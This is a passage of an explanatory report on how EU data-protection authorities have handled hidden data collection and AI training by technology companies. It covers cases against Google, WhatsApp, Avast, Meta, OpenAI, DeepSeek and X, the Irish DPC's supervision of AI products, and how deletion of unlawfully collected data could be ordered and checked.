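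Hamburg's data-protection commissioner began a procedure to stop Google's human review of voice AI recordings for three months. Google's lead authority was in Ireland, but the commissioner relied on the emergency power in Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows measures for up to three months. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings*, this appears to have been the first use of the power.

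Hamburg did not need to order Google to stop, though many headlines said it had. Google told the commissioner on 26 July that it had already suspended the review, and agreed to keep it suspended across the EU for the three months. In September, it announced that people would have to opt in before staff could listen to their recordings. On 26 August, Hamburg disclosed a separate investigation into Facebook, which had people check automatic transcriptions of voice messages in Messenger (Fortune, 2019).

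The Hamburg case is the closest precedent for human review of chatbot conversations. Google's users knew they were talking to a machine and that Google processed their voices, but many did not expect a person to listen. The case did not settle whether the earlier review had been lawful, because an authority using Article 66 only has to show an urgent need to act.

### Google's unclear account settings

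On 21 January 2019, the CNIL fined Google €50 million, the first large fine under the GDPR. The privacy organisations noyb and La Quadrature du Net had complained in May 2018, within days of the GDPR taking effect. After the complaints, the CNIL had followed the steps a person would take to set up a new Android phone with a Google account.

Google disclosed how it used people's data to personalise advertising, but it spread the explanation over several documents, and users sometimes needed five or six clicks to find the relevant information. Some of the descriptions were too general for users to understand how much data Google combined from its search engine, maps, video service and other products. The CNIL held that this breached the transparency rules in Articles 12 and 13.

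It also held that Google had no valid consent for personalised advertising. The setting was behind a "More options" button and switched on by default, and users had to accept all of Google's processing together to create an account. Google appealed and argued that it had worked hard on its consent process. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine on 19 June 2020.

Google's Irish office did not yet decide how Google processed Android users' data, so Google had no lead authority for this processing and the CNIL could act alone.

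In 2018, an Associated Press investigation found that Google kept storing some location data after people switched off "Location History", because a different setting, "Web & App Activity", also allowed it. That November, European consumer groups complained that Google was manipulating people into sharing their location. Ireland's DPC opened an inquiry in February 2020 into whether Google had a legal basis for using the data and was open enough about it. The DPC fined Google €403 million in September 2026, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Irský regulátor uložil Googlu pokutu 403 milionů eur za údaje o poloze* (2026).

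### WhatsApp and the phone numbers of non-users

WhatsApp offers to identify which of a user's contacts are on the service. To do this, it received the phone numbers in the user's address book, including those of people who had never used WhatsApp. It turned the non-users' numbers into shorter codes and kept the codes so that it could tell the user if one of those people joined.

In December 2018, after complaints from users and non-users, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating WhatsApp's transparency. It found that WhatsApp had not properly told non-users about its processing of their data, and that users had to piece together information from linked documents, some of which overlapped. WhatsApp also failed to explain clearly which data it shared with other Facebook companies and why.

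In December 2020, the DPC sent the other authorities a draft decision proposing to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Several objected, and the EDPB settled the dispute on 28 July 2021. It required the DPC to find additional breaches and impose a much higher fine. It also rejected the draft's conclusion that the codes made from non-users' phone numbers were no longer personal data. On 2 September 2021, the DPC announced its final decision, a fine of €225 million, which WhatsApp called disproportionate.

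So far, the courts have decided only whether WhatsApp may challenge the EDPB's decision. In December 2022, the EU's General Court dismissed WhatsApp's action because it considered the EDPB's decision an intermediate step. It held that WhatsApp could challenge only the DPC's final decision, in a national court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) reversed this on 10 February 2026, because the EDPB's decision bound the DPC and left it no discretion. The General Court must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR. The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) quotes WhatsApp calling the EDPB an "unelected authority" that the courts should be able to hold to account.

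WhatsApp may now cite the 2025 SRB ruling on coded data, but its position is weaker than Deloitte's because WhatsApp made the codes itself from numbers it had received.

### Avast's "anonymous" browsing histories

Avast, a Czech company, makes antivirus software that hundreds of millions of people have installed. The software and its browser extensions recorded which websites users visited. Avast passed these browsing histories to a sister company, Jumpshot, which sold analyses of them.

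Avast had removed only certain identifiers from the web addresses, although it said it had anonymised the data and that Jumpshot used them only to study statistical trends. The remaining history still linked the videos one person watched, the articles they read and what they searched for or bought. Someone who combined it with public information or another dataset could identify at least some of the users.

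The Czech data protection authority, ÚOOÚ, opened proceedings against Avast in February 2020, after a media scandal and an anonymous complaint. It used some documents from an earlier inspection of the company, which ran from July 2018 to March 2019. Avast told the authority that it had stopped supplying the data on 30 January 2020. It also argued that it had not known exactly what it was accused of. ÚOOÚ rejected this, noting that Avast's data protection officer had received copies from the case file in March 2020.

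In March 2022, ÚOOÚ fined Avast CZK 351 million, about €13.9 million, for conduct between April and July 2019. It found that Avast had no legal basis under Article 6 for passing on users' browsing histories and had breached Article 13 by not properly informing them of the purposes and legal basis. The EDPB's *Czech SA imposed fine of 13.9 million EUR* notes that the authority considered the breach more serious because Avast was a leading cybersecurity company that sold privacy tools. ÚOOÚ's president rejected Avast's appeal on 10 April 2024.

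Avast then went to court. On 30 September 2025, Městský soud v Praze (2025), Prague's municipal court, upheld the findings of both breaches but annulled the amount of the fine. ÚOOÚ's first decision had counted all 435 million of Avast's users, although some had opted out of sharing. ÚOOÚ's president later reduced the number to 100 million, a figure from Jumpshot's advertising, but also accepted that Jumpshot had other sources of data. The court could not reconcile these two positions. At the hearing, Avast put the number at about 54 million. ÚOOÚ did not find that number credible but said it would not have changed the fine. The court sent the case back to ÚOOÚ to reconsider the number of users and the penalty.

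ÚOOÚ said it had asked Avast for the figure during the proceedings, and that Avast offered its own estimate only in court. An authority investigating a coding tool could have the same problem. Recorded traffic may prove that the tool uploads projects, but only the company knows how many it received.

### Meta's hidden channel on Android phones

Many websites contain Meta's tracking pixel, code that notifies the company of visits. On Android phones, the Facebook or Instagram app listened in the background on a local port, a numbered channel that lets programs on the same device exchange data. When the user opened a website with the pixel in a browser, the pixel sent its cookie's identifier through the port to the app, which could link the visit to the user's account.

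EFF, the American digital rights organisation, explains that Meta could identify people even if they had cleared their cookies, hidden their IP address with a VPN or opened a private window. Android normally isolates apps from one another, but Meta got around this with a feature intended for software testing. The researchers who discovered the channel also found that on about three-quarters of the affected websites they tested from the EU, the pixel might start the transfer before the visitor had consented.

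Meta stopped the practice on 3 June 2025, the same day the researchers published their findings (PPC Land, 2025). Meta said there might have been a miscommunication with Google about Android's policies. According to Rep. Jan Schakowsky's office, American lawmakers wrote to Meta that this explanation "strains credulity" because such a precise technique could hardly be accidental.

The practice falls under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive because Meta obtained an identifier from the user's device, and under the GDPR because Meta linked that identifier to an account. No EU authority appears to have announced a decision on the practice by December 2026.

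### Who finds hidden collection, and how long a decision takes

The table gives the time from the opening of each case to the first decision to impose a fine. For the Hamburg case, that time starts in 2010, when Google admitted recording content. For the French Street View case, it starts with the CNIL's order. The last column compares each fine with about a year of the corporate group's revenue.

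| Case | What prompted it | Time to the fine | Fine | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street View, France | Regulator's inspection | 10 months | €100,000 | 0.0005% |
| Street View, Hamburg | Regulator's questions | About 3 years | €145,000 | 0.0004% |
| Google accounts, France | Complaints by privacy groups | 8 months | €50 million | 0.05% |
| WhatsApp, Ireland | Complaints by users and non-users | 2 years, 9 months | €225 million | 0.3% |
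| Avast, Czech Republic | Press reports and an anonymous complaint | 2 years | €13.9 million (amount annulled) | 1.7% |
| Google location data, Ireland | Complaints by consumer groups | 6 years, 7 months | €403 million | 0.1% |

Outsiders usually expose undisclosed collection. Journalists prompted regulators to act on Windows 10, voice recordings and Avast, and academics exposed Meta's hidden channel. Street View is the main exception because regulators were already asking what the cars recorded, though they learned about the content from Google. The discoveries about Grok Build, Claude Code and ZCode also came from outsiders, in each case independent developers.

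Regulators probably miss many cases of hidden collection because people cannot complain about something they don't know is happening. To find such cases itself, an authority would have to install popular software and record the traffic, much as cereblab did with Grok Build. The CNIL's tests of Windows and of Google's account setup show that authorities can do this work, but in both cases someone else had pointed the agency to the product.

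Consulting the other authorities can lengthen a cross-border case. The CNIL decided the Google accounts case quickly and didn't need their agreement, whereas disagreement between authorities and the EDPB stage added about seven months to the WhatsApp case. But that disagreement improved the result for complainants by raising the fine to at least four times what the Irish DPC had proposed. It also didn't cause most of the delay, because the DPC took two years to produce its draft. The Avast case drew no objections in the same consultation, yet still took four years to complete both stages at ÚOOÚ.

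### When authorities accept changes instead of a fine

Authorities have tended to negotiate when a company was able and willing to correct an existing product. The French procedure used against Microsoft was designed for this, since it ended if the company complied with the formal notice in time. The CNIL also gave up little by negotiating, because in mid-2016 it could fine a company no more than €150,000 for a first breach. Halving the telemetry from every Windows computer set to the basic level benefited users much more than such a fine would have.

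Negotiation remains common under the GDPR. The Czech data protection authority (ÚOOÚ) says in its annual report, *Výroční zpráva 2025*, that a letter pointing out a problem is often enough to get a company to fix it. In 2025, it issued only seven final fines in data protection cases, totalling CZK 14.7 million.

The public learns less when a company changes a setting after receiving a regulator's letter than when an authority fines it. An authority that issues a fine normally has to set out the facts and give reasons, and a court can review them. A company that only changes a setting may never have to disclose how much it collected before. The change may also come too late for users whose data the company has already taken.

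### Whether stopping early reduces the penalty

A company that stops a practice quickly can avoid an order but may still be fined for what it has already done. Google suspended its review of voice recordings before Hamburg could prohibit it, and Hamburg issued neither an order nor a fine. In the Street View case, two authorities fined Google even though it had stopped recording from the cars and deleted the data.

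In July 2019, Avast started asking users for direct consent and rewrote its privacy policy. In the Avast judgment, ÚOOÚ treated this early action as the only mitigating circumstance. The many aggravating circumstances included Avast's profit motive, its users' trust in a security company and its at least indirect intent. The changes also limited the period for which Avast was found liable, which ended in July 2019.

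By this standard, xAI's decision to switch off uploads within days and Z.ai's public apology should count in their favour if an authority investigates them. Deleting the data protects users, but it can also remove evidence of what a company collected and whether it used the data, so a company would be wise to keep a record of what it deletes. Cooperation matters too, and withholding source code from the CNIL counted against Google.

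### How fines compare with turnover

The CNIL's 2019 fine against Google under the GDPR was 500 times as large as its fine over Street View. Even so, the fines against Google and WhatsApp were less than a tenth of the maximum the GDPR allows for breaches of this kind, which is 4% of a group's worldwide annual turnover.

Avast, by far the smallest of these companies, received the largest fine relative to its revenue. This may partly reflect the facts of the case, since Avast sold histories that users had expected it to protect. But it also means that the largest companies can absorb a fine that would hurt a smaller competitor. Even a fine that is modest by Google's standards could seriously threaten an AI company with a few million euros in revenue.

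A fine's share of turnover is an imperfect measure of how well it deters. An order to stop an advertising practice or redesign a product can cost a company more than the fine, and publicity can do more damage than either. Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, two years before any authority fined it.

### The criticism that enforcement is too slow

Critics argue that by the time regulators reach a decision, the company has often replaced the product and earned more from the data than it will pay in fines. The consumer groups that complained about Google's location settings waited almost eight years for a fine.

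Much of this criticism is directed at Ireland's DPC. The campaign group Ekō accuses it of trying to bury a complaint against Meta. Ekō cites a former Meta executive's claim that the company saw the DPC as its "lapdog", and notes that one of Ireland's current commissioners used to work for Meta. Such connections justify scrutiny, but their existence does not prove that they influenced a case. The WhatsApp case is firmer evidence for the narrower charge of leniency, because other authorities examined the same facts and insisted on a far higher fine. However, the DPC has since imposed some of the largest fines under the GDPR, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, though there too the EDPB had to instruct it to impose a fine.

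The authorities reply that they lack staff. In its annual report, ÚOOÚ says that the companies in its most complex cases often have many times its resources, and that these cases take time from others. It received 3,854 complaints and tips in 2025, over 68% more than the year before, and attributes part of the increase to people using AI tools to write them. Courts have also strengthened complainants' procedural rights, so each complaint takes more work. ÚOOÚ considers it objectively impossible to decide all complaints within the time the courts require. In 2025, courts ordered it to decide six cases in which complainants had sued over its inaction.

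Czech law normally gives authorities 30 days to make an administrative decision and up to 60 in exceptional cases. Pokorný (2026), in *Agenda násobně narostla, rozpočet nikoliv*, reports that the Czech data-protection authority (ÚOOÚ) has been unable to meet these deadlines for several years. The authority acknowledges that it is breaking the law and blames a budget that has not grown with its workload.

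Lack of staff explains a good deal, but better-funded authorities would still have to prove their cases. The Avast decision came four years after the proceedings began, and a court still rejected the fine because ÚOOÚ had relied on an advertising claim. If authorities decided cases faster but on weaker evidence, they would lose more often.

In November 2025, the EU adopted a regulation meant to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, a lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate and submit a draft decision, with an extension of up to 12 months for complex cases. Under these limits, Ireland would have had to submit a draft decision on Google's location data by spring 2022 at the latest.

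## What have EU regulators done about AI companies?

Since 2023, Italy has blocked three chatbots, Ireland has taken X to court, and several companies have dropped or changed plans to train on people's data after talks with regulators. Regulators often got these results within weeks but have rarely published a decision on whether an AI company's data collection was lawful.

### Italy's action against ChatGPT

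On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not tell people what it collected, seemed to have no legal basis for training on personal data on such a scale, and did not check users' ages. The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time and therefore no lead authority.

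OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. On 11 April, the Garante set conditions for its return. OpenAI had to publish a proper notice, stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, give users and non-users a way to object, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. That same week, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that turned off their chat history and kept those conversations out of training. The timing suggests that Italian pressure contributed to this change, though other regulators were also asking questions.

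The full investigation took until December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a suitable legal basis, had not informed people properly, had failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 data breach and had no adequate age check. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media explaining how ChatGPT collects data and how people can object. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned.

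The Garante found that OpenAI had not settled on a legal basis before it began training, but it did not find that legitimate interest could never support training. It referred the question of OpenAI's continuing practices to Ireland's DPC, because OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Dublin in the meantime.

OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, and journalists reported in March 2026 that the court had annulled the fine. An annulled decision is a poor precedent for other authorities. But OpenAI made its April 2023 changes in response to the original order, not the fine.

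The Garante also blocked Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka, in February 2023. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing data without a legal basis, providing an inadequate privacy notice and having no effective age check.

### The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce

The EDPB set up a taskforce in April 2023 so that the authorities investigating ChatGPT would not contradict each other. Its May 2024 report gave preliminary views and made no finding against OpenAI. The taskforce treated collecting training data, preparing it, training the model, answering prompts and training on those prompts as separate stages that each need their own justification. It said a provider that wants to train on prompts must clearly tell users and be able to prove that it did. It also said companies cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, because they have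 to consider data protection when they design the system.

### DeepSeek and companies without an EU office

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in Europe in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, where it came from, what legal basis they had for using it and whether they stored it in China. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. By then, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

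Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, argued that DeepSeek sent prompts and uploaded files to China without showing that they would be protected there as they are in the EU. In May 2025, Kamp asked DeepSeek to meet the EU's conditions for these transfers, stop them, or withdraw its apps from the German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies then had to examine the report and decide whether to keep offering the apps.

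Fines have had little effect on companies beyond the authorities' reach. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos of faces from the web. Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined it more than €90 million in total, but the company maintained that EU law did not apply to it. Removing an app from the app stores immediately deprives its maker of new users, and the authority needs only Apple and Google to cooperate, both of which have offices in the EU. Removal works less well against a coding tool that developers install by typing a command.

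### The High Court case over X's posts

In July 2024, people on X noticed a default setting that allowed the company to train its chatbot Grok on their public posts. In early August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the High Court under Irish law for an urgent order suspending the processing. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of data from EU users' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. In September, it made that undertaking permanent, and the DPC ended the case.

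No judge ruled on whether X had been entitled to use the posts. The undertaking covered only the data from those three months, so it did not settle what X might do later. The DPC asked the EDPB for a general answer, which led to Opinion 28/2024.

In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into X's use of public posts by European users to develop the Grok models. The DPC is examining whether X had a legal basis, respected purpose limitation and informed people properly. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), X had answered several rounds of questions by the end of 2025, and the DPC was still gathering information.

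A separate Irish inquiry into Grok began in February 2026, after people used the chatbot to turn ordinary photos from the web into sexualised images of real people without their consent. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes the scandal. The 2026 inquiry is mainly about what Grok produced, while the 2025 inquiry is about the data X used to build it.

### Meta's pause and restart

Meta planned to start training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram content in June 2024, but paused that month at the DPC's request, after noyb complained to 11 authorities. It sent the DPC new documentation in February 2025 and began training on 27 May, four days after the Cologne court refused to stop it. Hamburg's commissioner had considered using the GDPR's emergency power against Meta but decided not to act alone.

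The pause lasted about 11 months. According to the Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta made several changes as a result of the talks. It notified all users and gave them more time to respond. It simplified the objection form and made it work inside the apps and in every European country. It also told users how to make all their published posts private, and improved its filters and its removal of identifying details. After completing a training run with European data, Meta must send the DPC a report on how well these safeguards work.

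In March 2025, LinkedIn told the DPC that it intended to start training its own models on EU members' data in November. After the DPC raised objections, LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and shortened the period they would come from. It also strengthened its measures for excluding members under 18 and added filters to keep out sensitive material from certain pages and groups, such as trade union content. LinkedIn had to report to the DPC within five months of starting the training.

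The DPC added that it "has not approved or found compliant" either company's use of people's data for training. It considered further intervention in LinkedIn's case unnecessary "at present". Neither company can therefore claim that its talks with the DPC authorised the training, and a user who believes the training is unlawful can still complain.

### Third parties' data from Grok Bot

By autumn 2026, AI agents were raising a harder problem than public posts. To carry out tasks for its user, an agent may need access to their email, messages and other accounts. Those accounts also contain what other people have written, often in confidence.

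In November, the DPC asked X to stop training AI models on information about third parties that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. The DPC called the practice a serious concern. X confirmed that it had suspended this training, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays reporting by POLITICO. Gerke, in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*, also describes the halt as provisional.

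The third parties in such a case are in the same position as the brother whose depression a user mentions to a chatbot. An agent makes the problem larger because it can collect years of correspondence without the user entering any of it.

X had already used the material for training when the DPC intervened. A suspension prevents further use, but it does not remove what a model has already learned.

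### The statement of 4 December 2026

On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed that it had been talking in the preceding weeks to a number of global technology companies about agents and other "personalised intelligence tools". Several had planned to use these tools to take data from private message services and train models on it. After what the DPC called extensive engagement, those companies clearly committed not to do so.

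The DPC said that training on private communications "is not compliant with the GDPR" and seriously invades the privacy of both users and the people who write to them. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 had left almost everything to case-by-case assessment. The DPC, the lead authority for many of the largest AI providers, now appears to have decided in advance that training on private messages would fail such an assessment.

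The statement contains no detailed reasoning, but existing rules largely support it. People who write to a friend do not expect a technology company to build a product from the letter, which weighs heavily against the company in the balancing test. The friend cannot consent on the writer's behalf. A company would also struggle to show necessity, because developers have built many strong models without using anyone's inbox. The ePrivacy Directive separately protects the confidentiality of communications, though the DPC relied on the GDPR.

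A company might argue that the ban is too broad and propose to train only on messages from which it had removed all identifying details, or only on messages whose sender and recipient had both agreed. If removing the details made the messages anonymous, the GDPR would no longer apply to training on them, but it would still apply to extracting the messages and removing the details. The DPC did not discuss either proposal. Both would be difficult to carry out, because a message about a divorce or an illness can identify someone without naming them.

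### What the commitments leave out

The DPC did not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* also notes, so it is unclear whether X is one of them. According to the November reports, X had already trained on third parties' data, whereas the companies in the DPC's statement had only "planned" to use private messages. The DPC may have been describing other companies or summarising several cases in one phrase.

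The firmest commitment the DPC obtained covers training on private communications, such as email and direct messages. It got less on special category data. Several companies had promised not to train on such data, and talks were continuing. The DPC's general position was that companies may not use special category data for training "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", so a company that obtains valid explicit consent could still use it.

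Much else remains outside the commitments:

- An agent may still read messages to carry out a task, and its provider may still store them. The statement deals specifically with training.
- Conversations between a user and a chatbot are not clearly "private communications" in the DPC's sense. If a user pastes a friend's email into a chat, the same words might count as a private message or as a prompt.
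- The DPC does not mention source code, repositories or other files on a user's computer.
- The promises bind only the companies that gave them. A provider with its main establishment in France, or with none in the EU, may have promised nothing.
- The DPC did not publish the text of the commitments, say how long they last or explain how it will check them, beyond saying that it will work to ensure that companies keep them and take further action where necessary.

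The DPC also reminded people that they can opt out of AI training and encouraged them to learn how each company's opt-out works. This advice indicates that training on other data continues by default. It helps users of the services, but not people who merely write to someone who uses an AI agent. Their only protection is the company's promise not to train, so it is more important that someone outside the company can verify that promise.

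### How the DPC supervises AI companies

The commitments came from supervision work by the Data Protection Commission (DPC). Privacy Laws & Business' *New responsibilities increase DPA workloads* explains that the supervision team works independently of the units that handle complaints and inquiries. In its September 2026 report, the DPC compares the method to a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Taking part is voluntary.

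In February 2025, for example, OpenAI told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to launch ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flight prices or book a table for a user. The DPC read OpenAI's data protection impact assessment and asked for a demonstration of the system's back end so that it could see the safeguards. It then recommended clearer information about the new technology. OpenAI rewrote its help page and added a warning at first use that people should watch what the agent does, because they are giving it considerable authority. OpenAI launched the agent in July.

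The DPC's recorded recommendations on ChatGPT Agent were about informing the user. Less than 18 months later, its chief concern about agents was for the people who exchange messages with the user. Regulators were learning about the technology as companies released it, and an early review could miss a problem that became obvious later.

Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt in this way with about 180 AI products and services. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations, and the companies involved included Airbnb, Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest, TikTok and X (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a Dublin conference in May that AI made up 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers and that generative AI accounted for 79% of that share (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and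 prepares to issue a report*).

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) often contacts companies first, even when engagement is voluntary. In 2025, it recorded 352 supervision engagements directly related to multinational technology companies. The companies initiated 152 of them, and the DPC initiated the other 200. These figures cover all kinds of products, not only AI.

If a company refuses to change its plans, the DPC can open a formal inquiry or go to court, as it did against X in 2024. That possibility is much of why companies take its recommendations seriously. A company that ignores them also knows the DPC has already read its impact assessment and identified the weak points.

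### Supervision compared with a formal inquiry

| | Supervision | Formal inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Company's part | Voluntary | The DPC can compel answers and inspect premises |
| Usual timing | Before launch | After a complaint or a suspected breach |
| Result | Recommendations and commitments | A decision, which can include orders and fines |
| What the public learns | What the DPC chooses to summarise | Normally the facts and the legal reasons |
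| Court review | Usually no decision to challenge | The company can appeal |
| Example | ChatGPT Agent: 5 months from notice to launch | TikTok's transfers to China: 3 years and 7 months to a decision |

Regulatory speed matters more for AI training than for most other uses of data, because a company cannot easily remove a conversation from a finished model. If the DPC had opened inquiries in autumn 2026 and waited for their results, the companies might have trained on private messages for years. Judged by speed, the December commitments are a considerable success.

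Formal decisions can also take effect long after they are issued. In April 2025, the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend its transfers of user data to China if it did not comply within six months. TikTok appealed, and in November the High Court put the orders on hold until it had heard the appeal. The DPC then took that ruling to the Supreme Court. So after more than four years, the DPC had found the transfers unlawful, but TikTok could continue them for the time being.

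Supervision has a different weakness because outsiders have to take its results on trust. They cannot see what the DPC recommended, which recommendations a company rejected or why the regulator was satisfied. The reports that Meta and LinkedIn must submit go only to the DPC. People whose messages a company had planned to use cannot take part in the talks and have no decision to challenge. Other AI companies learn where the limits are only through an occasional summary.

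The DPC could defend this secrecy on the grounds that companies are more willing to disclose an unfinished product if competitors will not learn about it. Several companies revealed their plans for private messages early enough for the DPC to stop them, and they might have said less if each disclosure had led to a press release. But this argument applies mainly to the talks. Once a company has made a final commitment, publishing the company's name and the exact wording of the commitment would reveal few trade secrets and would allow users, researchers and consumer groups to hold the company to it.

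A process that relies on what companies tell the regulator is also poorly suited to finding hidden collection. Even a formal inquiry can fail this way, as the TikTok case shows. TikTok said for years that it did not store European users' data on servers in China, then admitted in April 2025 that some had been stored there. The DPC opened another inquiry and inspected TikTok's offices as part of it that November. A supervision team reviewing documents before a launch would be even less likely to find an upload that the documents omit.

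The DPC completed four large-scale inquiries in 2025. Only one, into TikTok, concerned a multinational technology company, and none concerned training an AI model. The authority reviewed 180 AI products in five years, and its Grok inquiry was unfinished at the end of 2025. It has given AI companies a lot of advice but produced very little case law. It should both hold talks with companies to stop harmful plans in time and publish some decisions to establish what the law requires of everyone else.

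### Complaints as another way in

People outside the talks can make a data protection authority address the issue by filing a complaint. The authority must handle the complaint and tell the complainant the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if it does not. Complaints by noyb prompted several of the cases against Google and Meta.

In October 2026, noyb filed complaints against Scale AI, an American company that supplies AI developers with training data and human ratings of their models' answers. The complaints, which are allegations rather than findings, draw attention to a part of the industry that users seldom see, because they usually deal only with the company that offers the chatbot.

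### Where the coding tools stand

None of the actions described here concerned Grok Build's or ZCode's uploads, or Claude Code's hidden marker. The DPC's September report covers the years up to 2025, before all three cases, and the DPC's December statement mentions none of them. Authorities often investigate without announcing it, so they could be investigating any of these cases.

Some of the DPC's recent guidance nevertheless applies to these tools. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency came up in 72% of the supervision team's "decisions", which were presumably recommendations rather than formal rulings. Some companies believed they had good reasons to say little, for example that criminals who knew about a fraud-detection system might evade it. The DPC told them that informing people afterwards does not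 make up for failing to inform them beforehand.

If Claude Code's marker was personal data, the DPC's position leaves Anthropic little room to justify not disclosing it by arguing that disclosure would have warned resellers. xAI and Z.ai also cannot rely on having published source code in July or September, because that did not inform the people whose projects their tools had already copied.

Woollacott adds that the DPC warned companies against relying on notices that are hard to find, are not directed at users or belong to features people do not use. A line in a configuration file or a page about a different feature would not meet that standard for Grok Build. If Z.ai has no establishment in the EU, any national authority could also act against ZCode in its own country, as the Garante did against DeepSeek within two days of first questioning the company.

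## What can happen to the data, the model and the company after unlawful collection?

A data protection authority can order an AI company to stop using data it collected unlawfully, to delete the data and, in serious cases, to delete a model trained on it. The authority can also fine the company, and the people affected can sue for compensation. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company has deleted everything, and removing data from a trained model is much harder than deleting a stored file.

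### What an authority can demand and order

Article 58 of the GDPR, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives every data-protection authority the same basic powers. An authority can order a company to provide any information the investigation requires, access all the personal data involved, and inspect premises and equipment. An authority investigating a coding tool could therefore find out which projects reached the server, who opened them and where copies went, none of which cereblab and ferstar could see.

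If the authority finds a breach, it can:

- reprimand the company;
- order it to change its processing in a specified way by a deadline;
- restrict or ban the processing, temporarily or permanently;
- order it to erase data and notify anyone who received them;
- suspend transfers to a recipient outside the EU;
- fine it, in addition to these measures or instead of them.

Ignoring an order exposes the company to the GDPR's higher maximum fine, even if the original breach carried the lower one.

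The authority can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data without waiting for a request, whether the data came from the person concerned or from elsewhere. The CJEU held this in *Case C‑46/23* (2024), which concerned a Budapest district that had obtained residents' data from other public bodies to organise support payments during the pandemic. The ruling matters for hidden uploads because people who do not know their data was uploaded, like the Lyon invoicing firm's 2,000 clients, will not know to request its deletion.

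### What deletion has to cover

An uploaded repository can leave traces in several places, and each needs a different kind of deletion.

| What the company holds | How to delete it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original uploads | Remove the files from storage | A storage service may keep deleted files recoverable for a time |
| Backups and recipients' copies | Let backups expire or purge them, and notify recipients | The company may not know where every copy is |
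| Derived datasets, such as a search index or a cleaned training set | Trace each record to its source and remove it | The company may have discarded the link to the source |
| A trained model | Retrain it without the data, or withdraw it | The parameters contain no separate record to remove |

The duty to erase covers personal data, so a company can keep a count of how many projects use a particular programming language but not a training set that still contains developers' email addresses.

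Deletion may be harder if xAI stored identical files only once, as metadata that cereblab captured from Grok Build suggest. Each file's storage name included its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's content, and was in a folder labelled "dedup", apparently short for deduplication. If xAI's system worked this way, two customers with the same file might have shared one stored copy, so xAI could not safely delete one customer's project without checking whether other customers' projects relied on the same files.

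### How a regulator could check the deletion promises of 2026

Musk promised that "Zero anything whatsoever will remain" of the data users had uploaded, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Taken literally, the promise would cover derived datasets and any model trained on the uploads, though Musk may have meant only the stored files. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* notes that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion. Z.ai commissioned outside checks, but only after it had finished its corrections.

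A regulator seeking better evidence could start with the records of processing that Article 30 requires, which should list the types of data, the recipients and, where possible, the planned deletion dates. It could compare these with logs showing when each file arrived and was removed. Logs from the storage provider (Google for xAI, Alibaba Cloud for Z.ai) would be more convincing than the AI company's own summary.

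It could also require Z.ai to provide a record of every use of the private key and proof that the company had destroyed all copies. Once every copy was destroyed, any forgotten archive would be unreadable.

To find out whether uploads had been used to train a model, inspectors would need a list of the datasets used in each training run since the uploads began. They could search those datasets for material known to have been uploaded, ideally the strings cereblab planted, which should exist almost nowhere else. Finding one would show that the company had copied an upload into its training data. A failed search would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, since a filter might have removed those strings and left other people's code.

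Because deletion can destroy evidence, an authority can first order the company to keep the data but not use them while inspectors secure the logs. Individuals have a similar right under Article 18 if they need the data for a legal claim, but they must invoke it before the company deletes them. Even good logs cover only the copies the company recorded, so an authority can establish that deletion was thorough but can hardly rule out a forgotten copy on an engineer's laptop.

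### Can the company keep a model it trained unlawfully?

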